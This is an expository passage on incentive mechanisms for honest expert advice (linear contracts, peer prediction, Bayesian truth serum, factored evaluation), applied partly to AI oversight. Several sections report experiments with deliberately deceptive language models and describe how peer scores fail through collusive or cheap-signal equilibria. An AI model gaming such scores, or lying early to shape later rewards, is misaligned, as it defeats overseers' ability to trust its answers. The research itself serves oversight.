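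The principal can do better if she knows more. Suppose two experts can get the same information at the same cost, and the project needs either one piece of information or two, where an incomplete set is worthless. The best contract then gives one expert 40% and the other 20%, even though they are identical, and reduces the worst-case regret from 67% to 60%. If the project needs one piece and it costs just over 0.4, both experts stop, and she loses nearly 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. She loses nearly the same amount if the project needs two pieces and each costs just over 0.2, because the expert with the 20% share stops.

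These guarantees for several experts assume that the experts settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principal. When her decision requires information from everyone, an expert who expects the others to do nothing will do nothing too, and no choice of shares prevents this.

### Actions the principal doesn't know about

Linear contracts also have an advantage when an expert does the work himself instead of only giving advice, and may have options the principal has never thought of. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows only some of the expert's possible actions and judges a contract by the payoff it guarantees her. She can't make the expert pay her, and the worst possible output is zero. Carroll proves that, among all contracts she could fix in advance, a linear one gives the best guarantee.

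For example, suppose the expert gets a third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would leave him with 400 on average after his costs. He will only do something else if it leaves him with at least as much, so his share of the output must average at least 400. The principal keeps twice his share, so she gets at least 800 on average.

The principal knows very little about what the expert will do, but she knows the least he will accept. A linear contract turns this into a guarantee for her because her income rises and falls in proportion to his. To prove that no other contract guarantees her more, Carroll starts with an arbitrary contract and finds the average output and payment that would be worst for her. He draws a straight line that passes through that point and never falls below the original contract's payments. If she pays according to this line, the expert has at least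 as good a fallback as before, and her guarantee is no lower. Removing any fixed payment then raises her income without changing what the expert does.

Suppose the known action always produces 100 and costs the expert 25. If it were his only productive option, she could give him a quarter of the output and keep 75. But that would leave him with nothing after costs, so he would prefer any effortless action that produced even 1. The best guarantee comes from giving him a share of √(25/100), or a half. The known action would then leave him with 25, so he would choose another action only if it produced at least 50 on average, and she would keep at least 25.

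Paying a bonus for reaching a target can work out worse for her. Suppose she pays him 50 whenever he produces at least 80. The known action again leaves him with 25, but he might also have an effortless method that produces 80 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. On average, that method would earn him slightly more than 25 and leave her with about 15.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who knows the average result of each level of effort but not how widely the results vary. A linear contract again gives her the best guarantee, because the expert's average pay under it depends only on the average result. This also holds for work with several measured parts, each of which may have its own pay rate.

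The principal can sometimes improve on any fixed share by drawing the share at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2025) shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large, though she should still draw only from linear contracts.

A principal who knows exactly what the expert can do has less reason to use a linear contract. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to her. Moderate effort costs the expert 1 and gives an even chance of 1 or 7, while high effort costs 2 and raises the chance of 7 to five in six. The best linear contract leaves her with 3 on average. If she instead pays him 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, she keeps 3.5 on average. But to set this payment, she must know the costs and probabilities precisely. With a linear contract, she can search for a good share by trial and error, because paying slightly too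 large a share costs her only slightly more.

### Where sharing the value fails

The first requirement is that the principal can measure the value of the outcome, but a patient may be unable to say what her eyesight is worth in money. Hudson objects that it is often hard to write down how much each outcome matters, and that some outcomes could change what the principal values or how honestly she reports it. If the expert's share depends on the principal's satisfaction, he can gain by persuading her that she is satisfied.

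Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, measures this danger for any mechanism that pays for advice. Suppose that, without any such influence, honest advice would earn the expert *γ* more than his best lie. He also gains up to *D* from influencing the decision, his pay can vary by *L* depending on how someone grades the advice, and his own report can shift the probabilities of the grades by at most *ε*. Honesty is sure to remain his best strategy if

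*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

With *γ* = $20, *D* = $30, *L* = $100 and *ε* = 0.05, the condition fails, because $20 is less than $40. If the principal makes all payments ten times larger, it holds, because $200 is more than $130. But if *ε* is 0.15, the same increase raises the influence term from $30 to $300 and *γ* only to $200, so the condition still fails. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it can't make up for too much influence over the grade. Della Penna therefore recommends letting advice affect the decision while basing each adviser's pay on evidence that the adviser doesn't control, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

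The expert may also be unable to share losses. Suppose one project earns 1 for certain and another is equally likely to earn 3 or lose 3. The expert gets half of any profit but pays nothing towards a loss. He expects 0.5 from the safe project and 0.75 from the gamble, so he recommends the gamble even though it is worth nothing on average. Even an expert who could pay may want to withdraw once his research shows that a loss is likely. An AI system in training avoids this problem because it can receive negative scores. But a company that sells the system's services may still refuse to share its customers' losses.

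The most serious failure occurs when unknown actions could do great harm. Carroll measures output from its worst possible level, which he sets at zero. Suppose the known action still produces 100 at a cost of 25, but an unknown one could lose the principal 1,000. The best linear contract then gives the expert about 15% of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. She would pay him about 166 for producing 100, and the contract would guarantee her only an average loss of no more than about 207. She would do better not to employ him unless she could first prevent the harmful actions. Carroll also points out that no contract can guarantee her anything if the expert might be able to steal the whole output.

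## Scoring answers against one another when none can be checked

Suppose a patient sends a scan to two surgeons, who separately decide whether her eye is suitable for laser surgery. She can't follow their reasoning, and if she keeps her glasses, she will never learn whether either was right, but she can compare their answers. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) designed a way to score reports when the only evidence about them is other people's reports.

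### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying the surgeons when they agree, the obvious rule, can give them a reason to lie. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the auction site eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she earns a reward for agreeing with the next buyer, she will hide her bad experience.

Their numerical example also applies to surgeons. Suppose half of all patients like this one have suitable eyes. A surgeon recognises 85% of suitable eyes, but also calls 45% of unsuitable ones suitable, because many problems are hard to see. A surgeon who spots a problem is 79% sure that the eye is unsuitable. Yet he thinks there is a 54% chance that the other surgeon will call it suitable, so he is more likely to match her answer if he says "suitable".

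The patient could ask a third surgeon to grade the first two, but then she would need a way to make the third one honest.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, *peer prediction*, treats each report as a forecast of another report:

1. The surgeon says what he found.
2. The patient works out how likely the other surgeon is to say "suitable". The chance is 71% if he said "suitable" and 54% if he said "unsuitable".
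3. She scores this forecast against the other surgeon's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

A surgeon who has spotted a problem believes the chance is 54%. He wants the patient to use that figure, and she will if he tells the truth. If she pays $100 for a perfect forecast and deducts for the squared error, he expects about $75 from honesty and $72 from lying. He doesn't have to do the calculations himself, as long as he trusts her to do them correctly.

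The method works only if different findings lead a surgeon to expect different reports from his colleague. Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence. When it holds, honest reporting by both surgeons is an equilibrium, but honesty is a surgeon's best strategy only if his colleague is also honest.

The incentive to work can be small. A surgeon who says "suitable" without looking at the scan expects to earn only about $1 less than one who studies it and reports honestly. If studying the scan takes $5 worth of his time, the patient has to offer about $460 for a perfect forecast, and she can expect to pay each surgeon about $360. She also has to know all the percentages in the example.

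### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the patient to know these percentages. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other experts will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the experts predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

This favours honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. In the example, a surgeon who spots a problem expects 46% of surgeons to spot it, while one who sees nothing wrong expects 29% to. The average prediction lies between the two, so the surgeon who spots the problem expects his answer to be surprisingly common.

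Suppose a large number of surgeons read the scan, and the eye is unsuitable. About 55% say so, while the surgeons' average prediction for that share was 37.5% (Prelec uses the geometric mean). An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "unsuitable" earns 0.38 and "suitable" earns −0.30. A surgeon who has spotted a problem can't be sure that the eye is unsuitable, so he weighs both possibilities and expects 0.15 if he answers honestly and −0.19 if he lies.

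*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests of the method on people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful.

Researchers have since proposed many other mechanisms for answers that nobody can verify. Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

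### Using peer scores to control actions

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what experts do as well as what they report. In a medical version of their example, two surgeons each scan a patient's eye and then recommend either surgery or glasses. The eye is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable for surgery. If it is suitable, both scans are clear. If it is unsuitable, exactly one scan shows a problem, and it is equally likely to be either surgeon's. The patient wants both surgeons to recommend surgery if her eye is suitable and glasses if it isn't. Each surgeon gains 1 from recommending surgery, whatever the scans show.

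A surgeon with a clear scan (type H) thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other scan is clear too. A surgeon who sees a problem (type L) knows that the other scan is clear. The quadratic rule turns these beliefs into scores:

| Surgeon's report | Score if the other reports a clear scan | Score if the other reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scan (H) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Problem (L) | 1 | −1 |

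If the other surgeon is honest, type H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. Type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Each type therefore gains 2/9 by being honest.

The mechanism then tells both surgeons what to recommend. It deducts 1 from each surgeon's score when they recommend surgery, which cancels their gain from recommending it. If either surgeon disobeys, both get an infinitely low score, so both obey and the patient gets the first-best outcome.

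Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works far more generally. With two or more experts and a finite number of types, a principal can get the experts to do anything they are able to do, even if they strongly prefer not to. She scales up the peer scores until an expert would lose more by lying than they could ever gain from it.

For this result to hold, the principal must know what each type of expert believes about the others, although the experts' beliefs don't have to be consistent with one another. Each type's beliefs must also differ from every other type's. If a surgeon who loves operating and an impartial one have the same beliefs about their colleagues, the principal can't use the peer score to tell them apart.

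Finally, the result requires that rewards have no limit. If two types' beliefs in the example differed by only one percentage point, a lie would lower the expected peer score by 0.0002. To offset a gain of 1 from lying, the principal would have to multiply the scores by 5,000. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest it may motivate mechanisms that depend less on the details of experts' beliefs.

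A principal who doesn't know these beliefs may be able to learn them. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who pays people to label images over many rounds. She uses their reports to estimate how their observations are related, and sets payments that keep honesty the best strategy even if her estimates are somewhat wrong. As the estimates improve, she can pay less. Her total overpayment grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over a hundred times as many rounds she overpays only ten times as much. No other method can do better in the worst case.

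Han and colleagues assume that experts' skills never change and that experts care only about the current round. But a model's skills change constantly during training, and a model that plans ahead might lie early on to influence later payments.

### Peer prediction among language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a language model to make the forecasts, so the principal doesn't have to know what the experts believe. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to expect anyone to say 4. Better-informed people can therefore predict the answers of less-informed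 people more easily than the other way round.

To score a model's answer to a question, Qiu and colleagues compare it with each other model's answer:

1. A separate model, the predictor, sees three earlier questions and how both models answered them.
2. The predictor gives the probability that the other model would write the answer it actually wrote.
3. It does this again without seeing any of the first model's answers.
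4. The first model's score is the logarithm of the probability from step 2 minus the logarithm of the one from step 3. Its total is the sum of these scores.

In one example, three models answered a question about the law of evidence. Conditioning on one model's answer lowered the log probability of another's from −309.0 to −325.4, which reduced the first model's score by 16.4 points. Its total was −16.7, while the others scored 34.9 and 33.8. These totals also include how well each answer predicts itself, a term the proofs omit, but the ranking is the same without it.

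The predictor can also earn a logarithmic score for the accuracy of its probabilities. Qiu and colleagues didn't use this score in their experiments because they expected small models not to be deceptive.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. With honest predictions, a model's expected score measures how much information its answers contain about the others' answers. Distorting an answer can't add information, so it can't raise this score.

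In the second theorem, the models can start with different beliefs, drawn independently from the same population, as long as the differences are limited. With enough models and predictors, it is very likely that none can gain more than a small amount by lying. Halving this amount requires at least roughly four times as many predictors.

#### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The predictor had only 135 million parameters.

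The model's original accuracy was 50.8%.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say that retraining on peer scores recovered most of the loss, though after the longer periods of deceptive training the model regained only about half of what it had lost. Peer scores still worked better than grades from an AI judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

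#### Comparison with an AI judge

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. An AI judge grading answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. The pattern was similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

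Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone, but a weak juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and dishonest testimony does a lot of damage.

The results are less regular than this explanation suggests. With two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one honest and one deceptive, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the predictor had 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion.

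A larger predictor can also make the scores worse. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. A principal who has a trustworthy judge about as capable as the experts should therefore probably use the judge.

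The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

### Equilibria that tell the principal nothing

Honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, both surgeons could call every eye suitable. Neither would gain by changing strategy alone, and each would expect about $92, compared with an average of $78 if both were honest. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, one surgeon could always report a clear scan while the other always reported a problem. Again, neither would gain by changing alone, and the patient would never have surgery.

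One remedy is to reward only agreement that is specific to the question. The patient can send the surgeons many scans, measure how often they agree about the same scan, and subtract how often their answers match on different scans. Surgeons who always say "suitable" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. In the example, honest surgeons agree on 62.5% of scans and their answers to different scans match 54.5% of the time, so they are rewarded for the 8-point difference.

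In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang et al. (2026) use a related method to decide which sources a language model should rely on. They split a draft summary into individual claims, find each source's position on every claim, and score the sources for informative agreement. Rewriting the summary without the unreliable sources made it more accurate.

Experts also gain nothing from uninformative answers under Qiu and colleagues' score, since an answer that never varies can't improve the predictor's forecasts. But a principal with no prior knowledge can't rule out experts who consistently swap their labels, so that "suitable" means "unsuitable". Han and colleagues cite a proof that no mechanism of this kind can prevent this. The swap loses no information, so the patient could detect and reverse it using a few scans with known answers.

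Experts also have to reach the honest equilibrium. Chen et al. prove in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that, under their rules, language models that adjust their behaviour over repeated rounds settle into a truthful equilibrium. In their experiments, the models also became more accurate without correct answers to learn from.

### Mistakes that experts share

Peer prediction can reward honesty, but an honest expert may be wrong. The person who set the puzzle about the circles for the 1982 SAT got the answer wrong. If surgeons all learned the same mistake from a textbook, their answers would predict one another well, and the patient would see no sign of the mistake. Language models are especially likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text.

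Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert has no incentive to report a piece of information if no other expert has it and it doesn't help predict the others' answers. They suggest using a large and varied group, which could include people as well as models, so that no expert can be sure of being the only one who knows something. They describe this as a heuristic and say they aren't satisfied with it.

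The makeup of the group affects the results. Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and told some to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive copies scored lower than the honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

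To check that the method doesn't just reward the majority answer, Qiu and colleagues also tested it with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families. Peer prediction still did better with weaker predictors, which is good evidence that it can do more than reward agreement with the majority. However, models from different families may still have learned the same misconceptions, which could also help explain the poor results in general knowledge. The best safeguard is to test the method on similar questions with known answers before relying on it.

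### Cheap signals

Experts may find something that predicts their colleagues' answers better than the truth does. Lu and Kong, in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, discuss scientific reviewers whose ratings depend partly on who wrote a paper or how long its proofs are. Two reviewers who both judge by proof length will agree more often, with less work, than two who try to follow the proofs.

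The temptation can be large. Suppose half the patients are over 40 and the surgeons know each patient's age. If both surgeons call every patient over 40 unsuitable and everyone else suitable, each one's answer completely reveals the other's. Under Qiu and colleagues' score, each would earn 0.69 on average, compared with 0.015 if they read the scans and reported honestly. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only experts who report or distort their own judgement of the question.

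The patient can prevent this by telling the predictor her age before it makes either forecast. A surgeon who reports only the patient's age then adds no information and earns nothing. The earlier answers give Qiu and colleagues' predictor some of this protection by showing how the other model usually writes. But a principal can correct only for the low-effort signals she has thought of. Lu and Kong propose a way to correct biased ratings without past data or prior knowledge.

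### Experts with different starting beliefs

Miller and colleagues' basic method requires the surgeon to share the patient's view of how other surgeons behave. In the example, the patient forecasts a 54% chance that the surgeon's colleague will say "suitable" if the surgeon reports a problem, and a 71% chance if he doesn't. The surgeon does best to choose the report whose forecast is closer to his own belief, which means reporting a problem only if he puts the chance below about 62%. If he has spotted a problem but thinks there is a 70% chance that his overoptimistic colleague will say "suitable", he expects a higher score if he hides it.

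The Bayesian truth serum doesn't solve this, because it still assumes that the experts start with the same beliefs, even if the patient doesn't know them. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem is the best answer so far, since individual differences average out in a large group. They suspect that peer prediction detects deception better in science and mathematics because models disagree less about those subjects to begin with, and that other subjects may need larger groups.

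The theorem requires each new expert's starting beliefs to be an independent draw from the population. Copies of one model share starting beliefs, so adding a hundred of them would do little to average out the differences.

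## Breaking a question into parts that can be judged

Checking surgeons' reasoning might expose a mistake they all share, which comparing their answers can't do. Factored evaluation judges a whole answer by combining small checks, such as whether a surgeon has reported a trial's results correctly.

### How the procedure works

In Ought's example, one expert tells the patient that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another tells her that surgery will pay for itself over ten years in avoided costs and saved time. The patient, who is the judge, can't tell which answer is better, so she asks a subquestion about which factors she should consider. Two experts again compete. One lists appearance and effectiveness, and the other lists fraud and mutations.

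A new judge has to choose between these lists. If he can't decide, he asks which factors appear in the most relevant Reddit posts and the latest clinical trial. Another judge can settle this by reading them. The new judge uses the winning answers to choose a list. The patient then asks how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, and uses the answer to choose between "yes" and "no".

At every level, the expert whose answer the judge picks earns the higher score. At the lowest level, the judge can read the source, so a false answer loses and experts do best to tell the truth. The judge one level higher then gets true answers to his subquestions. If these are enough to identify the better answer, honesty is the best strategy there too, and so on up to the patient.

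Ought demonstrated the procedure with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The experts had read the Wikipedia article. The judge hadn't, and had to decide whether the ship could have worked. She asked for the best argument that one answer was better than the other, and then how strong that argument was. A new judge saw only the question about the argument's strength and the experts' answers to it, and asked another subquestion. This continued until a judge could choose between the answers without asking anything.

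### Using the choices to train a model

If a language model had written both answers about the ship, the judge's choice would be its training reward. Ought describes this as effectively the same as *iterated amplification* with reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It alternates two steps:

1. In amplification, a person tackles a question with the help of several copies of the current model, which answer subquestions.
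2. In distillation, the developer trains the model to do alone what the person and the copies did together.

The improved model then helps with harder questions. In the version that matches factored evaluation, the person and the copies choose between two answers instead of writing one, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they choose. Training in rounds avoids building a whole tree for every question, because the model can directly answer the easier questions it has already learned to answer. However, any mistakes the model learns in one round affect the rewards in the next.

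Ought first asked people to break up the task itself, but gave several reasons for breaking up the evaluation instead. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Experts who can already write a good answer shouldn't have to assemble it from fragments. And a learning system can't determine from an example of good work how much worse its own attempt is, but it can learn from a choice between two answers which one is better.

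### Ought's experiments

In 2019 Ought asked judges what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. A judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, could read all of it. Neither expert could lie about a quotation or where it came from, so judges could rely on the quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge with its own pair of answers.

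After some months, Ought had not shown that the honest expert won reliably. One tree ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict, although 22 people worked on 195 assignments for its 42 subquestions. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to contest. Judges also made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading a question. Ought had expected players to discover good lines of questioning by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only the rules of the game or album reviews. It concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time.

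Ought (2020) tested a simpler design without live questioning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then defended the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step and said how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

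The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. A step failed if roughly its most sceptical judge rated the conclusion less than 23% likely. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that accuracy fell below 60% under two other settings. The results also didn't show whether trees with subclaims did better than trees with quotations alone, so they are weak evidence that more decomposition helps.

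Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics excited him. He was actually excited by its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is missing.

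Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters that later became a research assistant. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) called factored evaluation "yet unproven" and described forecasting as a practical place to work towards it. Answering questions in 2022, Ought said that choosing a task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing the mechanism. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or the task was a poor test of it.

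Elicit kept the idea of splitting questions. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it could ask whether the participants knew who had received a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo.

### The cost of a full tree

Suppose each judge asks three subquestions, down to four levels below the patient's question. The tree then needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 judgments. If each is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the patient gets the right answer with probability 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. The dishonest expert would then win 70% of the time, so the score would reward lying. Honesty earns the better score only if each judgment is right at least 99.4% of the time.

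The final answer is much more reliable if it can still be right when one subquestion is answered wrongly. Suppose the three subquestions are separate routes to the same conclusion, and the judge follows the majority. The final answer is then right about 99% of the time with the same 121 judgments. But the patient can't always arrange this. The risks, the costs and her own preferences are different parts of her decision, and getting two of them right doesn't make up for getting the third wrong.

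She can instead ask several judges to make each judgment. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule that keeps collecting votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With 99% accurate judges and a lead of two votes, each judgment is right 99.99% of the time and the whole tree is right about 99% of the time. This takes about 247 votes instead of 121. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of judgments, so a lead of four would give the same reliability for a million judgments.

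Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models asked to solve the whole puzzle had almost always failed with more than six discs. Here, each vote on a move came from a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the twenty-disc puzzle without an error.

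Voting removes only mistakes that judges make independently. If half of the 1% error rate in the patient's tree comes from questions that every judge gets wrong, the whole tree will be right at most 55% of the time, however many judges she adds. Meyerson and colleagues found some shared errors even in their puzzle, where one move needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and very long ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short answers.

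The puzzle was easier than the patient's case in two ways. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into moves, while the patient has to work out what to ask. Also, nobody was trying to mislead the model, whereas an expert scored on winning looks for the falsehood that most judges will believe, and voting can't remove that kind of error. The experiment shows that a long chain of judgments can be reliable when each one is easy, but not that judges can break an open-ended question into easy ones.

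### Checklists as training rewards

Developers already train language models with a shallower kind of decomposition, in which a judge model checks an answer against a list of criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) defines the score as

*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *wₘgₘ*,

where *gₖ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wₖ* is the weight of that criterion. Its method splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. According to Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, this made judges more accurate and reward models more stable on several open-ended tasks. They explain that an overall grade forces a judge to weigh many qualities at once, while each yes-or-no verdict concerns only one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that an overall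 grade can hide which part of an answer made it succeed or fail.

The gains from training can be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 instructions, with an average of about seven criteria each, and trained a small model on four fifths of them. On the rest, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The judging cost only about $12. But the paper also used these remaining instructions to choose the best version of the model, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive, so some of the gain may reflect the first judge's biases.

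Adding up criteria makes the score less sensitive to a single failure than Ought's rule that every step must pass, but it can also deduct too little for a serious one. With ten equally weighted criteria, a report that overlooks the patient's thin cornea may lose only a tenth of its score, even though the omission makes its advice dangerous. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study by Zhang in which judges who graded the whole answer with a detailed rubric did better on tasks that required completeness than judges who checked one item at a time. Splitting the evaluation made it harder to notice what the answer had left out, as also happened with Ought's film reviews.

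### Knowledge that doesn't split

Some of Ought's judges reached the wrong conclusion because the meaning of a review didn't fit into quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature. Clues that they were older, such as one being a college graduate, were scattered through a review of up to 5,000 characters, while a quotation could contain about 200. In another review, a paragraph described one small humiliation after another in the heroine's life, and its praise for the film was clear only from the paragraph as a whole.

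Ought hoped that larger trees would solve this, since experts could then argue about tone and context. That may work when somebody knows which pieces belong together, but they have to suspect a connection before they can ask about it. For example, a patient's slightly dry eyes and her job in the dry air of an aircraft cabin might each seem unimportant to a judge who sees only one of them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that research the safety of later AI systems. The final question is how likely a new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Even after the question is broken into parts, experts disagree about some subquestions that require judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Decomposition can still help if each subquestion is easier to judge than the original, but Bowkis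 and colleagues regard it as an open question how often that is true in this field.

The other problem is combining the answers when they are probabilities. Suppose the patient starts with even odds that surgery is safe for her, and three trials each favour safety by three to one. If the trials are independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three relied on the same faulty eye test and so amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. Three judges could each assess a trial correctly, and the judge above them could still be overconfident by treating the trials as independent. Asking "Do these trials share a method?" would help here, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections are unknown, and that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. They conclude that existing procedures don't handle this well.

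### Whether a layperson can judge experts at all

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) doubts that people can safely delegate thinking they couldn't do themselves. He argues that the main obstacle is the client's ignorance. He starts from a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Clients like these don't know what is possible or what to ask, and they can't improve the work by trial and error because they can't tell when it has gone wrong.

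Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves too much, because people delegate such work all the time. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone alone, for instance. Wentworth answered that delegation usually succeeds because the work is fairly standardised and experts can tell when other experts do it badly. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have some idea of what should work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to keep track of customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but couldn't have picked out a good programmer beforehand.

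Vanessa Kosoy considers the argument uncharitable. Kosoy's reasons are that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that a developer could train an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But Kosoy also asks how anyone would know whether this training still worked on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Factored evaluation meets part of Wentworth's objection, since experts check other experts and each has a reason to expose a rival's mistakes. The judges still have to ask the right subquestions and combine the answers. Ought had difficulty finding good lines of questioning, which suggests that this is a large part of the work. Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and then following it. When a commenter made a similar proposal, Wentworth replied that a client who doesn't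 understand lines and colours can't judge a plan for checking them either, and advised that she learn to draw.

Wentworth expects a client with partial knowledge to do better than one with none. For example, a patient who has read about dry eyes can at least ask about them. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how much a procedure helps non-experts by giving them questions that are hard for them but easy for specialists, then comparing their answers with the specialists' answers.

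## Making experts argue against each other

Ought's judges had to find the right subquestions themselves, which was hard. The patient can leave this to a second expert who gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Courts do something similar when they hear a lawyer for each side instead of relying on one neutral investigator. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason for this based more on effort than on honesty.

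### Paying two advocates

Suppose a patient will have surgery if she sees evidence for it and none against, and will rule it out if she sees evidence against it and none for. If she sees both or neither, she will wait a year. Looking for either kind of evidence takes $10 worth of an expert's time and succeeds 60% of the time. She can't observe how hard anyone looks, and she pays the experts based only on her decision.

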